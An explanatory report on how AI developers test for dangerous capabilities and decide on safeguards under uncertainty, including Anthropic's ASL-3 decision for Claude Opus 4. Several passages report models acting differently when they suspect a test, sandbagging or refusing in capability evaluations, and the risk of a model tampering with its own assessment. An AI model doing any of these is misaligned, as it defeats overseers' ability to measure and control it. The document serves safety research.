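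The study measured what models can detect when someone asks them. It is harder to establish whether they notice a test unprompted and whether they then act differently. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, offers some evidence on both. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of hazardous episodes when its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39 per cent otherwise. Suspicion may not explain the difference, since in one episode the model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour in a simulated test but did the dangerous thing anyway. An experiment by OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, cited in *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), provides more direct evidence. A model behaved covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being in a test, and less often when they introduced such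 reasoning.

These experiments concern what models choose to do. In tests for a capability threshold, the corresponding worry is that a model will do worse than it can. Anthropic saw something like this in September 2026, when it tested whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could help with biological weapons. It used a "helpful-only" version, without the usual safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. Even this version occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic believed the effect was too small to change its conclusions. But a developer cannot tell from a low score alone whether the model was unable or unwilling to do the task, so it needs other evidence.

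Evaluators can check a model's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a model check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for refusals and sandbagging. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this works only if a model that hides its abilities says so in its visible thinking. Anthropic thought a model would be unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it. That is plausible for present models, but Li and colleagues note that models can recognise a test without saying so. A transcript that doesn't mention sandbagging is therefore weaker evidence against it than an admission would be for it.

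Anthropic disclosed another possible weakness in the same round of testing. Its staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 itself to debug the testing software and analyse the results. A model with hidden aims could in principle have tampered with its own assessment. Anthropic found no sign of such aims and thought the risk insignificant for this model, but expected the problem to matter more as staff accept code changes they do not fully understand.

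### Scores that are too high to use

A test can tell two models apart only if at least one of them gets some of it wrong. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 was solving close to 100 per cent of the hacking challenges in Cybench when given 30 attempts at each. With that many attempts, even a model that solved each challenge one time in ten would get about 96 per cent of them. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer use its existing cyber tests to track progress. Its staff had also seen Opus 4.6 do things in informal testing that the company had not expected so soon and that the tests did not capture.

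Researchers call a test saturated when models have reached the top score. The developer then cannot tell from the test whether a model is only just good enough to pass, and therefore far below the threshold, or well beyond the test and close to the threshold. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had saturated many of its most concrete, objectively scored tests. Anthropic then had to look for acceleration in the overall trend, which it called "highly noisy and backward-looking", and collect impressions from staff who used the model.

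Developers can ask outside experts instead, but experts disagree. Anthropic had three chemistry specialists rate how much Mythos 5.1 would help someone develop a weapon, on a scale from 0 to 4. Two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable expert. The third gave it 0, the rating for a model that offers nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search. Anthropic found that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of that finding, noted how much the finding depended on this kind of labour-intensive work.

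High scores can also be misleading because test questions and answers leak into training data, which researchers call contamination. Opus 4.6 scored 99.79 per cent on a 2025 American mathematics competition, and Anthropic said it was concerned that contamination had inflated the result. A model with web access can also recognise the benchmark during the test and look up the answer key. *The Evaluation Differential* explains that the score then partly measures skill at finding answers.

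Contamination, unlike sandbagging, makes a model look more capable than it is, so it is unlikely to make a developer miss a danger. But it spoils tests that the developer needs to rule a capability out, since nobody can tell from a high score whether the model worked out the answers or remembered them. Developers can write new questions and keep them private, though this adds work for specialists who are already in short supply.

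### What a run of failures proves

Even if the test matches the threshold, the testers elicit the model's best work, and the model does not deliberately underperform, a finite number of failed attempts leaves some doubt, which statisticians can quantify.

If a model succeeds at each attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper limit on the success rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

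1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

A model with any higher success rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of failing every time. The same formula applies whenever an event has not yet happened. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics and related research, uses it to set an upper bound on the failure rate of a robot that has so far always succeeded.

But an attacker does not have to succeed on the first attempt. Someone who can try *k* times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds 2 per cent of the time looks unreliable, but over 100 tries it gives an attacker an 87 per cent chance of at least one success. The table combines the two formulas to show the highest success rate that a run of failures does not rule out, and the chance that an attacker with 100 tries would succeed at least once at that rate.

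| Failures in a row | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

If testers make 100 attempts and all fail, the success rate could still be high enough that an attacker who also makes 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed. To rule out a chance of success above 1 per cent, the testers need about 300 failures for every attempt the attacker makes. This is feasible for short questions that a computer can mark, but hardly feasible for an attack on a simulated company network that takes hours to run, and even less so for a laboratory trial.

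Whether tests can rule a capability out also depends on the success rate the threshold specifies, and most thresholds specify none. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives an example of a threshold with a specified rate. A model crosses it if at least 10 per cent of its attempts to write code that spreads through a network and causes damage succeed. If 29 independent attempts all fail, testers can exclude that rate with 95 per cent confidence. But a model that succeeded 9 per cent of the time would count as safe, even though an attacker who used it 50 times would have a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

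Rare harms are especially hard to rule out by adding questions to a test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a benchmark of 520 prompts and two models, one that produces something harmful once in 1,000 prompts and one that does so once in 2,000. The worse model is 77 per cent as likely as the better one to get through all 520 prompts without a harmful answer, so a tester who sees no harmful answers learns little about which model they have.

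### When attempts are not independent

These figures are already too optimistic for most real tests, because the formula assumes that each attempt is independent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined cases in which developers had reported zero or near-zero success. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted the tasks that a model solved in up to 30 attempts, and Google counted a challenge as solved if any of between 5 and 30 attempts worked. None of these numbers can be used directly as *n* in the formula.

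Repeated attempts at one task tend to fail for the same reason. A model that lacks a tool it needs will fail every time, but it may succeed for an attacker who supplies the tool. In the extreme case, a single hidden factor determines the outcome of every attempt, so a hundred failures provide no more evidence than one. The upper limit on the success rate is then 95 per cent, as it is for *n* = 1. Deliberate underperformance is such a factor, because a model that fails a test on purpose will fail however often the testers repeat it.

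An attacker's attempts may not be independent either, since attackers learn from failures and keep what they have gained. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate how much this matters for tasks with several stages. Testers often divide such a task into milestones and start the model at each one, because a model that fails at an early stage would otherwise never reach the later ones. In the researchers' example, a model fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. They ask how many attempts an attacker could make before the chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1 per cent, at a confidence level of 97.5 per cent.

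The test results cover 169 attempts if every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, but only 10 if the attacker keeps every completed milestone. The figures differ because an attacker who has to start again needs four successes in a row, which is very unlikely when each is rare, while one who keeps their progress can repeat each step until it works. An intruder who has stolen a password usually still has it after the next step fails, so the lower figure may be more realistic for many cyberattacks.

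A hidden factor that affects every milestone in a task can also raise the chance that a model completes the whole task. Suppose a task has two milestones, and the model passes each 10 per cent of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of passing both with one attempt at each is 1 per cent. If the model passes both whenever the attacker has found the right approach, and fails both otherwise, the chance is 10 per cent. Testing each milestone separately would give the same results in both cases.

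### Arguing from an easier task

Developers have nevertheless ruled capabilities out, usually by showing that a model cannot do something easier. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) defines it as a claim that a system cannot perform certain tasks even if nobody tries to stop it, and says that developers had relied mainly on such claims to argue that their systems could not cause a catastrophe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches how a developer might build a full safety argument this way, by breaking the claim that a system is too weak to cause serious harm into smaller claims that it has not crossed specific red lines, and giving evidence for each.

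To support an inability argument, testers choose a task that any model above the threshold should be able to do. They then elicit the best performance they can from the model being tested. If it still fails, they can infer that it is below the threshold.

The easier task also reduces the statistical problem. A model above the threshold might carry out a real attack only once in 100 attempts, but it should nearly always manage a necessary early step. Kaur illustrates this with invented figures, in which a procedure succeeds against dangerous models 90 per cent of the time and against safe ones 10 per cent of the time. A single failure then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine, and two independent failures multiply them by 81. The 520-prompt benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence as one failure. In practice, nobody knows such success rates precisely,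 and a tester who chooses a step that dangerous models can skip will draw the wrong conclusion.

For example, Anthropic asked people with biology PhDs to construct catastrophic scenarios using Mythos Preview, and none produced a plan without critical shortcomings. Planning is only a small part of making a weapon, so people who cannot produce a sound plan with the model's help presumably could not do the rest. Specialists working with the model did consistently produce largely feasible scenarios. Their success shows that the task was possible, but it also means that the trial is reassuring only about people without the specialists' knowledge.

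As models improve, it becomes harder to argue that they lack a capability. For its former AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic had set scores on shorter tasks below which it could easily say that a model was not yet able to automate entry-level research. Opus 4.6 roughly reached those scores. This did not show that the model could replace a researcher, since that takes sustained work over weeks on loosely defined problems. But Anthropic could no longer use low scores to rule the capability out, so it relied on qualitative impressions and a survey of its staff instead.

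The developer can respond by writing harder tasks, as Anthropic said it might. These have to be harder than what the model can already do but easier than what the threshold describes, and that range narrows with each new model. The tasks also take longer to write, run and mark as they come closer to real work. Eventually the only task a model still fails may be the dangerous activity itself, which nobody can safely test. *Safety Cases* (2024) rates inability arguments as potentially strong but likely to scale poorly, because an AI system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities too.

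By September 2026, Anthropic no longer tried to rule out that its models had passed the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The company said it was difficult to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 had passed that threshold, and treated the model as though it had.

### Margins between tests

A finding that a model lacks a capability can also go out of date, because the developer may continue to train the model. Developers can't test continuously, so they try to establish that a model is far enough below a threshold to remain below it until the next test. *Safety Cases* describes a large margin of this kind as essential to an inability argument, but considers the argument not quite conclusive even for GPT-2, a weak model from 2019. GPT-2 is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but it is difficult to rule out that later scaffolds will make a system dangerous.

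Google DeepMind says the margin between a model and a capability threshold can be set in effective compute or in months. The developer chooses test scores that indicate a model is at least that far from the threshold, and tests again before the margin runs out. Anthropic's 2023 policy set a sixfold margin in effective compute and required testing at every fourfold increase, which left a factor of only 1.5 to cover errors in the estimate.

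A margin works if ability grows smoothly with training, because a developer can then translate a test score into a distance from the threshold. But ability sometimes grows in jumps. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*, the success rate of OpenAI's models in capture-the-flag exercises, a type of hacking contest, rose from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 76 per cent by November. If OpenAI had set a warning level at 50 per cent and tested every three months, one result would have been well below the level and the next far above it. A margin measured in training would also have missed the gain from the experimental scaffold that doubled Opus 4.6's score without further training.

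Testing more often during training reduces the gap. OpenAI says it will assess a checkpoint, a saved version of an unfinished model, if its forecasts suggest that the model might pose a severe risk before release. Anthropic tested several checkpoints of Opus 4.6 and found that some did better in biology and others in hacking or autonomous work. It therefore based its assessment on the highest score any checkpoint achieved in each test, which guards against missing an ability that is weaker in the final model.

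Only automated tests are practical to run frequently. Expert probing and human trials of Mythos Preview took so long that Anthropic ran them on an earlier version. It then compared the two versions on automated tests and concluded that their dangerous abilities were similar. This comparison is informative when the automated tests are still difficult for the models, but if both versions score near the top, the later one could be considerably more capable without the tests showing it.

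## How much doubt is enough to act

A model that fails every test may still have crossed a capability threshold, so a company that acts when it "cannot rule out" a capability has to decide how probable the capability must be before it acts. OpenAI said Astra's early results were strong enough that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, which could mean a probability of 5 per cent or 60 per cent.

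No framework appears to give a figure for how much doubt is enough to act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and found that none of the companies stated the risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but does not specify an acceptable probability. xAI, the developer of Grok, set its threshold for misuse at more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion of damage, also without a probability. Anthropic and Google have revised their frameworks since that study, but still use words such as "plausible" and "cannot rule out".

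If a company stated the risk it would accept, outsiders could work out how much doubt should make it act. Suppose it would accept a 0.1 per cent chance of a disaster, and thought an unprotected model past the threshold had a 1 per cent chance of causing one. It could then continue without new safeguards only while the chance that its model had crossed the threshold was below 10 per cent.

### Weighing doubt against the cost of acting

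A fixed limit on risk takes no account of what it costs to reduce the risk. Decision theorists usually compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it can be expected to prevent. For an interim measure, this means that a company should act if

*p* · *q* · *r* · *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, and *q* is the chance that an unprotected model past the threshold causes severe harm before the company determines whether it has crossed. The measure removes a share *r* of that risk. *L* is the loss if the harm occurs, and *C* is the cost of the measure. Dividing both sides by *q* · *r* · *L* gives the break-even value of *p*, above which the measure is worth its cost.

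Suppose *L* is $200 billion, *q* is 1 per cent and *r* is 50 per cent. If the model has crossed the threshold, the measure prevents an expected loss of $1 billion. A pause that costs $100 million is worthwhile if *p* exceeds 10 per cent, and safeguards that cost $10 million are worthwhile if *p* exceeds 1 per cent. A company that put *p* at 5 per cent should therefore add the safeguards but not pause.

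If the company can choose either the safeguards or the pause, it should compare the pause's extra cost with the extra risk it removes. Suppose the safeguards remove half the risk and the pause removes 90 per cent. The pause costs $90 million more and removes another 40 per cent of the original risk, so it is worthwhile only if *p* exceeds about 11 per cent.

Some precautions take so little effort that they are worth taking before there is a particular reason to suspect a model. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI was already planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity.

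The rule also implies that a company should expect many false alarms. If it pauses whenever *p* reaches 10 per cent, about nine in ten pauses at that level will prove unnecessary. Ten such pauses would cost $1 billion, and the one that was needed would prevent an expected loss of $1 billion. A false alarm therefore does not show that the company was wrong to pause. But false alarms may lead staff and customers to take the next warning less seriously.

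Most of *C* falls on the developer and its customers, while most of *L* would fall on other people, so a company that counted only its own losses would wait for much stronger evidence before acting. Partly for this reason, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024) think regulators are better placed than companies to define acceptable risk.

Regulators elsewhere often give more weight to safety than the expected-cost rule does. Under a British principle that other countries have adopted, operators in the middle range of risk must keep reducing it until the cost would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. If that meant ten times the benefit, the $100 million pause would be worthwhile at 1 per cent. Koessler and colleagues also report a limit for the Dutch nuclear industry that is especially strict on large accidents. It works out at one in 100,000 a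 year for an accident that kills ten people and one in a billion for an accident that kills a thousand, so the acceptable probability falls ten-thousandfold when the number of deaths rises a hundredfold.

### What a clean test changes

When a test finds no dangerous capability, *p* should fall, but how far depends on how often the test misses the capability. Suppose reviewers start with a *p* of 30 per cent, and the test misses the capability in 40 per cent of the models that have it but never raises a false alarm.

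Out of 1,000 such models, 300 have the capability, and 120 of those pass the test anyway. All 700 models without the capability pass too. So 120 of the 820 models that pass have the capability, which leaves *p* at 14.6 per cent. If the test missed only 10 per cent, 30 of the 730 models that passed would have the capability, and *p* would be 4.1 per cent. In general, for a test with a miss rate *m* and no false alarms, the new probability is

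*p* · *m* / (*p* · *m* + 1 − *p*)

Given the costs above, the company should still pause after a clean result from the weaker test. If the better test gives a clean result, the company should drop the $100 million pause but keep the $10 million safeguards. The company should drop the safeguards as well only if the test misses fewer than about 2.4 per cent of dangerous models.

A second clean result helps if the two tests fail for different reasons. A clean result from another independent test with a 40 per cent miss rate would reduce *p* from 14.6 to 6.4 per cent. But if the model lacked the same tool in both tests, the second result would hardly reduce *p*.

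The calculation is harder if the model might be underperforming on purpose, because nobody then knows the miss rate. In a safety case, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) acknowledges that every statement about such a system's capability "carries an unmeasurable error". The safety case therefore relies on controls that do not depend on measuring capability, such as checks on the code an AI agent produces. A developer that distrusts its tests has a similar reason to prefer safeguards that work whether or not the model has crossed the threshold.

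### When it pays to wait

A company cannot recall a model once its weights have been published or stolen. Since the company can end a delay later, it has a reason to wait if better evidence is coming, even when the current evidence would not justify a permanent restriction.

Suppose that restricting a model permanently would cost $400 million, and would prevent an expected loss of $1 billion if the model has crossed the threshold. With *p* at 30 per cent, the restriction prevents an expected loss of only $300 million, so a company deciding immediately should not impose it. If the company could first run a test that was never wrong, it would impose the restriction only in the 30 per cent of cases that needed it, at an average cost of $120 million. That is $180 million less than the expected loss from leaving the model unrestricted. The company should therefore wait for the test if the delay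 costs less than $180 million and the model is secure in the meantime.

An imperfect test is worth less. It would save $162 million on average with a 10 per cent miss rate and $108 million with a 40 per cent miss rate.

A test result is useful for a decision only if it could change that decision. If the restriction cost only $10 million, the company should impose it even after a clean result from either test, so it has no reason to wait for the result. Waiting also makes little sense if no better test is coming, or if its result would arrive too late to affect the decision, as a laboratory trial's might. Some evidence comes only from use, so a company that withholds a model learns little about how attackers and defenders would use it. A limited release may provide some of that evidence at lower risk than a full release.

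### The precautionary principle and its critics

Environmental regulators have argued for decades about whether to act before they have proof. The United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* contains the best-known version of the precautionary principle. It states that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread statement, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

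The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces the idea of precaution partly to cases such as asbestos, where regulators waited for proof of harm until it was too late to prevent much of it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the same reasoning to the risk that AI causes human extinction. It argues that because conclusive evidence may come too late, human rights law already obliges states to regulate.

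The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a rule against creating risks forbids them all. He also thinks people who invoke the principle often focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is. But he accepts that it can make sense to spend money to guard against a small chance of disaster, as governments do with terrorism.

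His objection applies clearly to AI models that are good at hacking, because defenders can use the same ability to find and fix flaws. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features only to a small group of testers. This keeps the features from many defenders as well as many attackers. A company that had to avoid any step that might lead to a serious cyberattack could neither release such a model nor withhold it.

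One reply is to apply the precautionary principle only when the evidence of danger passes a fixed minimum. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel points out that the evidence of harm from the precaution might pass the same minimum, and the principle would then recommend both taking the precaution and not taking it. He thinks the solution lies in proportionality, matching the response to the risk, but he finds most accounts of it too vague.

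One way to account precisely for lost defensive uses is to include them in *C*, the cost of the pause, in the expected-cost rule. If defenders would have used the model to prevent $300 million of damage during the pause, the pause costs $400 million instead of $100 million, and the break-even value of *p* rises from 10 to 40 per cent. Giving trusted defenders access would lower the break-even value again.

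Steel also discusses the argument from inductive risk, which holds that how much evidence someone needs before accepting a claim depends partly on how bad it would be to accept it wrongly. This explains how a company can reasonably treat a model as dangerous for security purposes while its scientists decline to say that it is. The scientists want to report the model's abilities accurately, while the security team has to weigh the harm of a needless precaution against the harm of a stolen model.

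Steel also proposes, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that decision-makers should avoid rules that scientific uncertainty can paralyse. A developer that acts only once tests have proved a capability follows such a rule, since inconclusive tests could delay action indefinitely. The expected-cost rule could have the same defect if a company refused to apply it without a precise value for *p*.

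Some decision rules need no probabilities. One is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but it works poorly for safeguards that might fail. The worst outcome with such a safeguard is that the attack succeeds anyway and the company has also paid for the safeguard, so a company strictly following maximin would not adopt it. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits maximin to cases where, among other things, people care little about the gains they give up. Cheap safeguards fit that condition better than long pauses do.

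Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the option that could fall least short of the best one in the worst case. Applied to the expected losses in the example above, it favours the $400 million restriction, because restricting a safe model would waste $400 million, whereas failing to restrict a dangerous one would leave the company $600 million worse off than restricting it. For a choice like this one, the rule gives the same answer as the expected-cost rule with *p* at 50 per cent, so a company that uses it acts as if it had chosen that probability, even though it never named one.

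A company might instead keep a precautionary rule but ignore very small risks. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) proves that, given some further assumptions, this also creates problems. If the company ignores small *increases* in risk, its preferences can become inconsistent. For example, it could approve fifty successive increases of 0.1 percentage points, each small enough to ignore, and reach a total it would have rejected at the start. If it ignores any risk below a fixed *level*, it can no longer judge each decision separately. Ten models that each had a 0.9 per cent chance of causing a disaster would all pass a 1 per cent cut-off, but together they would have about an 8.6 per cent chance of causing at least one, assuming the risks were independent. Stefánsson notes that defenders of the principle could reject the conditions of rational choice that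 his proofs rely on.

### Making decisions with uncertain numbers

The expected-cost rule depends on numbers that nobody has measured, and a plausible change in one of them can reverse the decision. The table keeps *L* at $200 billion and *r* at 50 per cent, and varies only the chance that an unprotected model past the threshold causes severe harm.

| Chance of severe harm (*q*) | Break-even *p* for a $10 million measure | Break-even *p* for a $100 million measure |
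|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 1% |

Researchers have better data for some dangers than for others. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate expected harm by multiplying the number of attacks a year by their chance of success and the damage each success causes. They subtract the harm that would happen without AI and adjust the result for how widely the developer releases the model. For hacking, they start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion), but many of the other inputs are illustrative values they chose themselves. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too limited to support a number.

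Koessler and colleagues warn that a strict limit on risk gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. Regulators could check the estimates, or require companies to divide a scenario into steps and ask different assessors about each step. For now, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk estimates to help set capability thresholds and inform decisions, but not as the sole basis for either. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests starting with a few scenarios and making thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same answer.

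Even with better methods of combining evidence, someone has to decide in advance which probabilities will trigger monitoring, restrictions or other measures. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes one such method, Bayesian networks, which link uncertain factors such as a model's abilities, attackers' incentives and the strength of defences, and calculate how evidence about one affects the others.

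A similar problem arises in the debate about AI welfare, where some people want to protect any AI system with a significant chance of being sentient. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) objects that if nobody can tell whether a system's chance of sentience meets that threshold, nobody can apply the principle with confidence. Reviewers may likewise be unable to say whether *p* is above or below 10 per cent.

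But they may not need to agree on an estimate. If their estimates range from 5 to 20 per cent, the $10 million safeguards are worthwhile at every estimate in that range, so they can add them immediately. They disagree only about the $100 million pause, which is the decision a better test could change.

Ranges help less when the possible loss is extreme. If *L* were a thousand times larger and nothing else changed, the $100 million pause would be worthwhile even at a *p* of 0.01 per cent, and hardly any test could show that a dangerous capability was less likely than that. A company that reasoned this way might never release anything. But this reasoning assumes that *q* stays at 1 per cent, and a catastrophe a thousand times larger is probably much less likely. There is almost no evidence on whether it is a thousand times less likely, so people who agree about a model's test results can still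 disagree about whether to pause.

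## Adding safeguards before the question is settled

When the burden of safeguards is small enough to justify on weak evidence, a company can release a model with the protections the higher level requires and keep testing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all did this between May and August 2025 because they could not tell how much their latest models would help someone make a biological or similar weapon.

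### Why Anthropic could not clear Claude Opus 4

Anthropic decided to apply ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 before testers had determined whether the model needed them. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's previous leading model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the ASL-3 threshold to need only the baseline ASL-2 protections, but it had improved at tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic therefore planned the stricter protections for its next most advanced model. It wanted them working before they became necessary and expected to need practice at running them.

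A model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain or make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. Most of Anthropic's tests were "rule-out" evaluations, which can clear a model that does poorly on them. A "rule-in" evaluation, which is meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold, sets a higher bar and usually requires a trial with people. A model can do too well on rule-out tests for its developer to clear it, but not well enough on a rule-in test to prove it dangerous.

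Anthropic ran one trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. Anthropic had worked out beforehand that the risk would stay acceptable if the model multiplied scores by 2.8 or less, and that a factor of 5 or more would create significant additional risk.

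The control group averaged 25 per cent and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent, which Anthropic reported as a factor of 2.53. Participants with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released alongside Opus 4, averaged 42 per cent, a factor of 1.70. Every participant made critical errors.

The result of 2.53 was below the 2.8 limit, but both averages had a margin of 13 percentage points either way. If the control group had averaged 22.5 per cent instead of 25, the same Opus 4 score would have reached the limit. Anthropic decided that the result was too close to rule out ASL-3. The trial was small, but Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which covers seven developers, lists no such trial for the other six.

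The table shows the trial and Anthropic's other ASL-3 biology tests that had a fixed threshold. In the two virology tasks, the model worked as an agent through a long process, designing genetic sequences and laboratory protocols. It had five attempts.

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon-planning trial with people | Acceptable up to 2.8×; significant extra risk from 5× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
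| Virology task 1 | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out; above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Questions on laboratory skills | Human level in all four parts | Three of four | Not reached |
| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' screening | A workable design that evades several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |

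These results conflict. Opus 4 passed the rule-in mark on one virology task, but it did slightly worse on the weapons questions than Sonnet 3.7, which had beaten the experts on 18 of them. The questions with images did not resolve the conflict, because Sonnet 3.7 had already outscored the experts on those too. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists tested the models for three days and thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, though it still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried.

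Anthropic based its decision on more than the scores. Sonnet 4 scored between the rule-out and rule-in thresholds on both virology tasks, which calls for further evaluation. Anthropic still ruled out ASL-3 for it, citing its weaker result in the trial and Deloitte's view that it performed much like Sonnet 3.7. For Opus 4, both the trial and the specialists gave cause for concern. Anthropic had released all its earlier models under ASL-2, and Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, called the launch the "first real test" of the company's policy.

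### Ruling out the level above

Anthropic's policy allowed it to release a model under ASL-3 without settling whether the model required ASL-3, as long as it could rule out that the model required ASL-4. For weapons, the ASL-4 threshold was the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state programme, for example by designing a new weapon.

In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4 scored 0.45 and Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.41 on questions about engineering harmless organisms in unusual ways, a difference well within the margin of error. On four of six computational biology tasks, both models were clearly below the rule-out bar. On the other two, a substantial number of answers exceeded the lower bound, and Anthropic found that models could get some high scores by looking up or remembering published results. A specialist who spent two days exploring weapon design with Opus 4 found it about as capable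 as Sonnet 3.7.

ASL-4 also had a threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In one run, Opus 4 beat Anthropic's mark for training a simulated four-legged robot, but it did worse than Sonnet 3.7 on a newer set of research tasks. All the Anthropic researchers surveyed agreed that Opus 4 could not do an entry-level researcher's job.

Some of this evidence is weak. Anthropic called its account of the ASL-4 weapons threat preliminary and had no passing score for the questions on unusual biology. It also recognised that comparing each model only with the previous one could miss a gradual approach to the threshold. But Opus 4 had made so little progress on the relevant skills that the conclusion was probably right.

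### What the ASL-3 safeguards did

The people Anthropic consulted thought an attacker would need a model's help many times over a long period. Anthropic therefore aimed the new deployment safeguards at universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that reliably get past its protections. The safeguards are not meant to stop every isolated fact from getting out.

The main defence is a set of classifiers, separate language models that check users' messages and Claude's answers and can block an answer as Claude writes it. Anthropic described prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that might be legitimate but resemble the dangerous ones, then generated artificial examples of each to train the classifiers. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Slower, more accurate monitoring runs afterwards to find what they missed. Outside researchers can earn rewards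 for reporting jailbreaks, which Anthropic hoped to fix within days or weeks. Vetted organisations can get exemptions for legitimate work.

In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.43 per cent of clearly harmful requests. With the safeguards on, that rose to 98.76 per cent, because the classifiers blocked all the harmful answers to the biology prompts. The tests used simple single requests, so the result is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would stop a determined attacker.

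Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to make the model's weights harder to steal. Anyone who needs access to the weights must get a second person's approval, and company devices run only approved software. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large, copying them out under this limit would take a long time, and the unusual traffic might reveal the theft.

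The standard does not try to stop state-sponsored attackers who target Anthropic specifically, or insiders with access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic excluded the state attackers because it judged that a model below ASL-4 would add little to the harm they could already do. The security measures were therefore sufficient only if Anthropic had correctly ruled out ASL-4.

### The unused way back

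Anthropic said at the launch that it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold. It does not appear to have used that option, or to have announced a final decision on whether Opus 4 reaches the threshold.

Anthropic soon shifted its focus to the next level, ASL-4. In August 2025, it tested the updated Claude Opus 4.1 with rule-out evaluations for ASL-4 and some additional automated tests for ASL-3. For a later model, it ran a virology trial with human participants that was aimed at ASL-4. The laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025 might have helped settle the older question about ASL-3, but too few participants succeeded. By September 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Mythos 5.1 as though it had passed the lower weapons threshold, again without a firm finding that it had.

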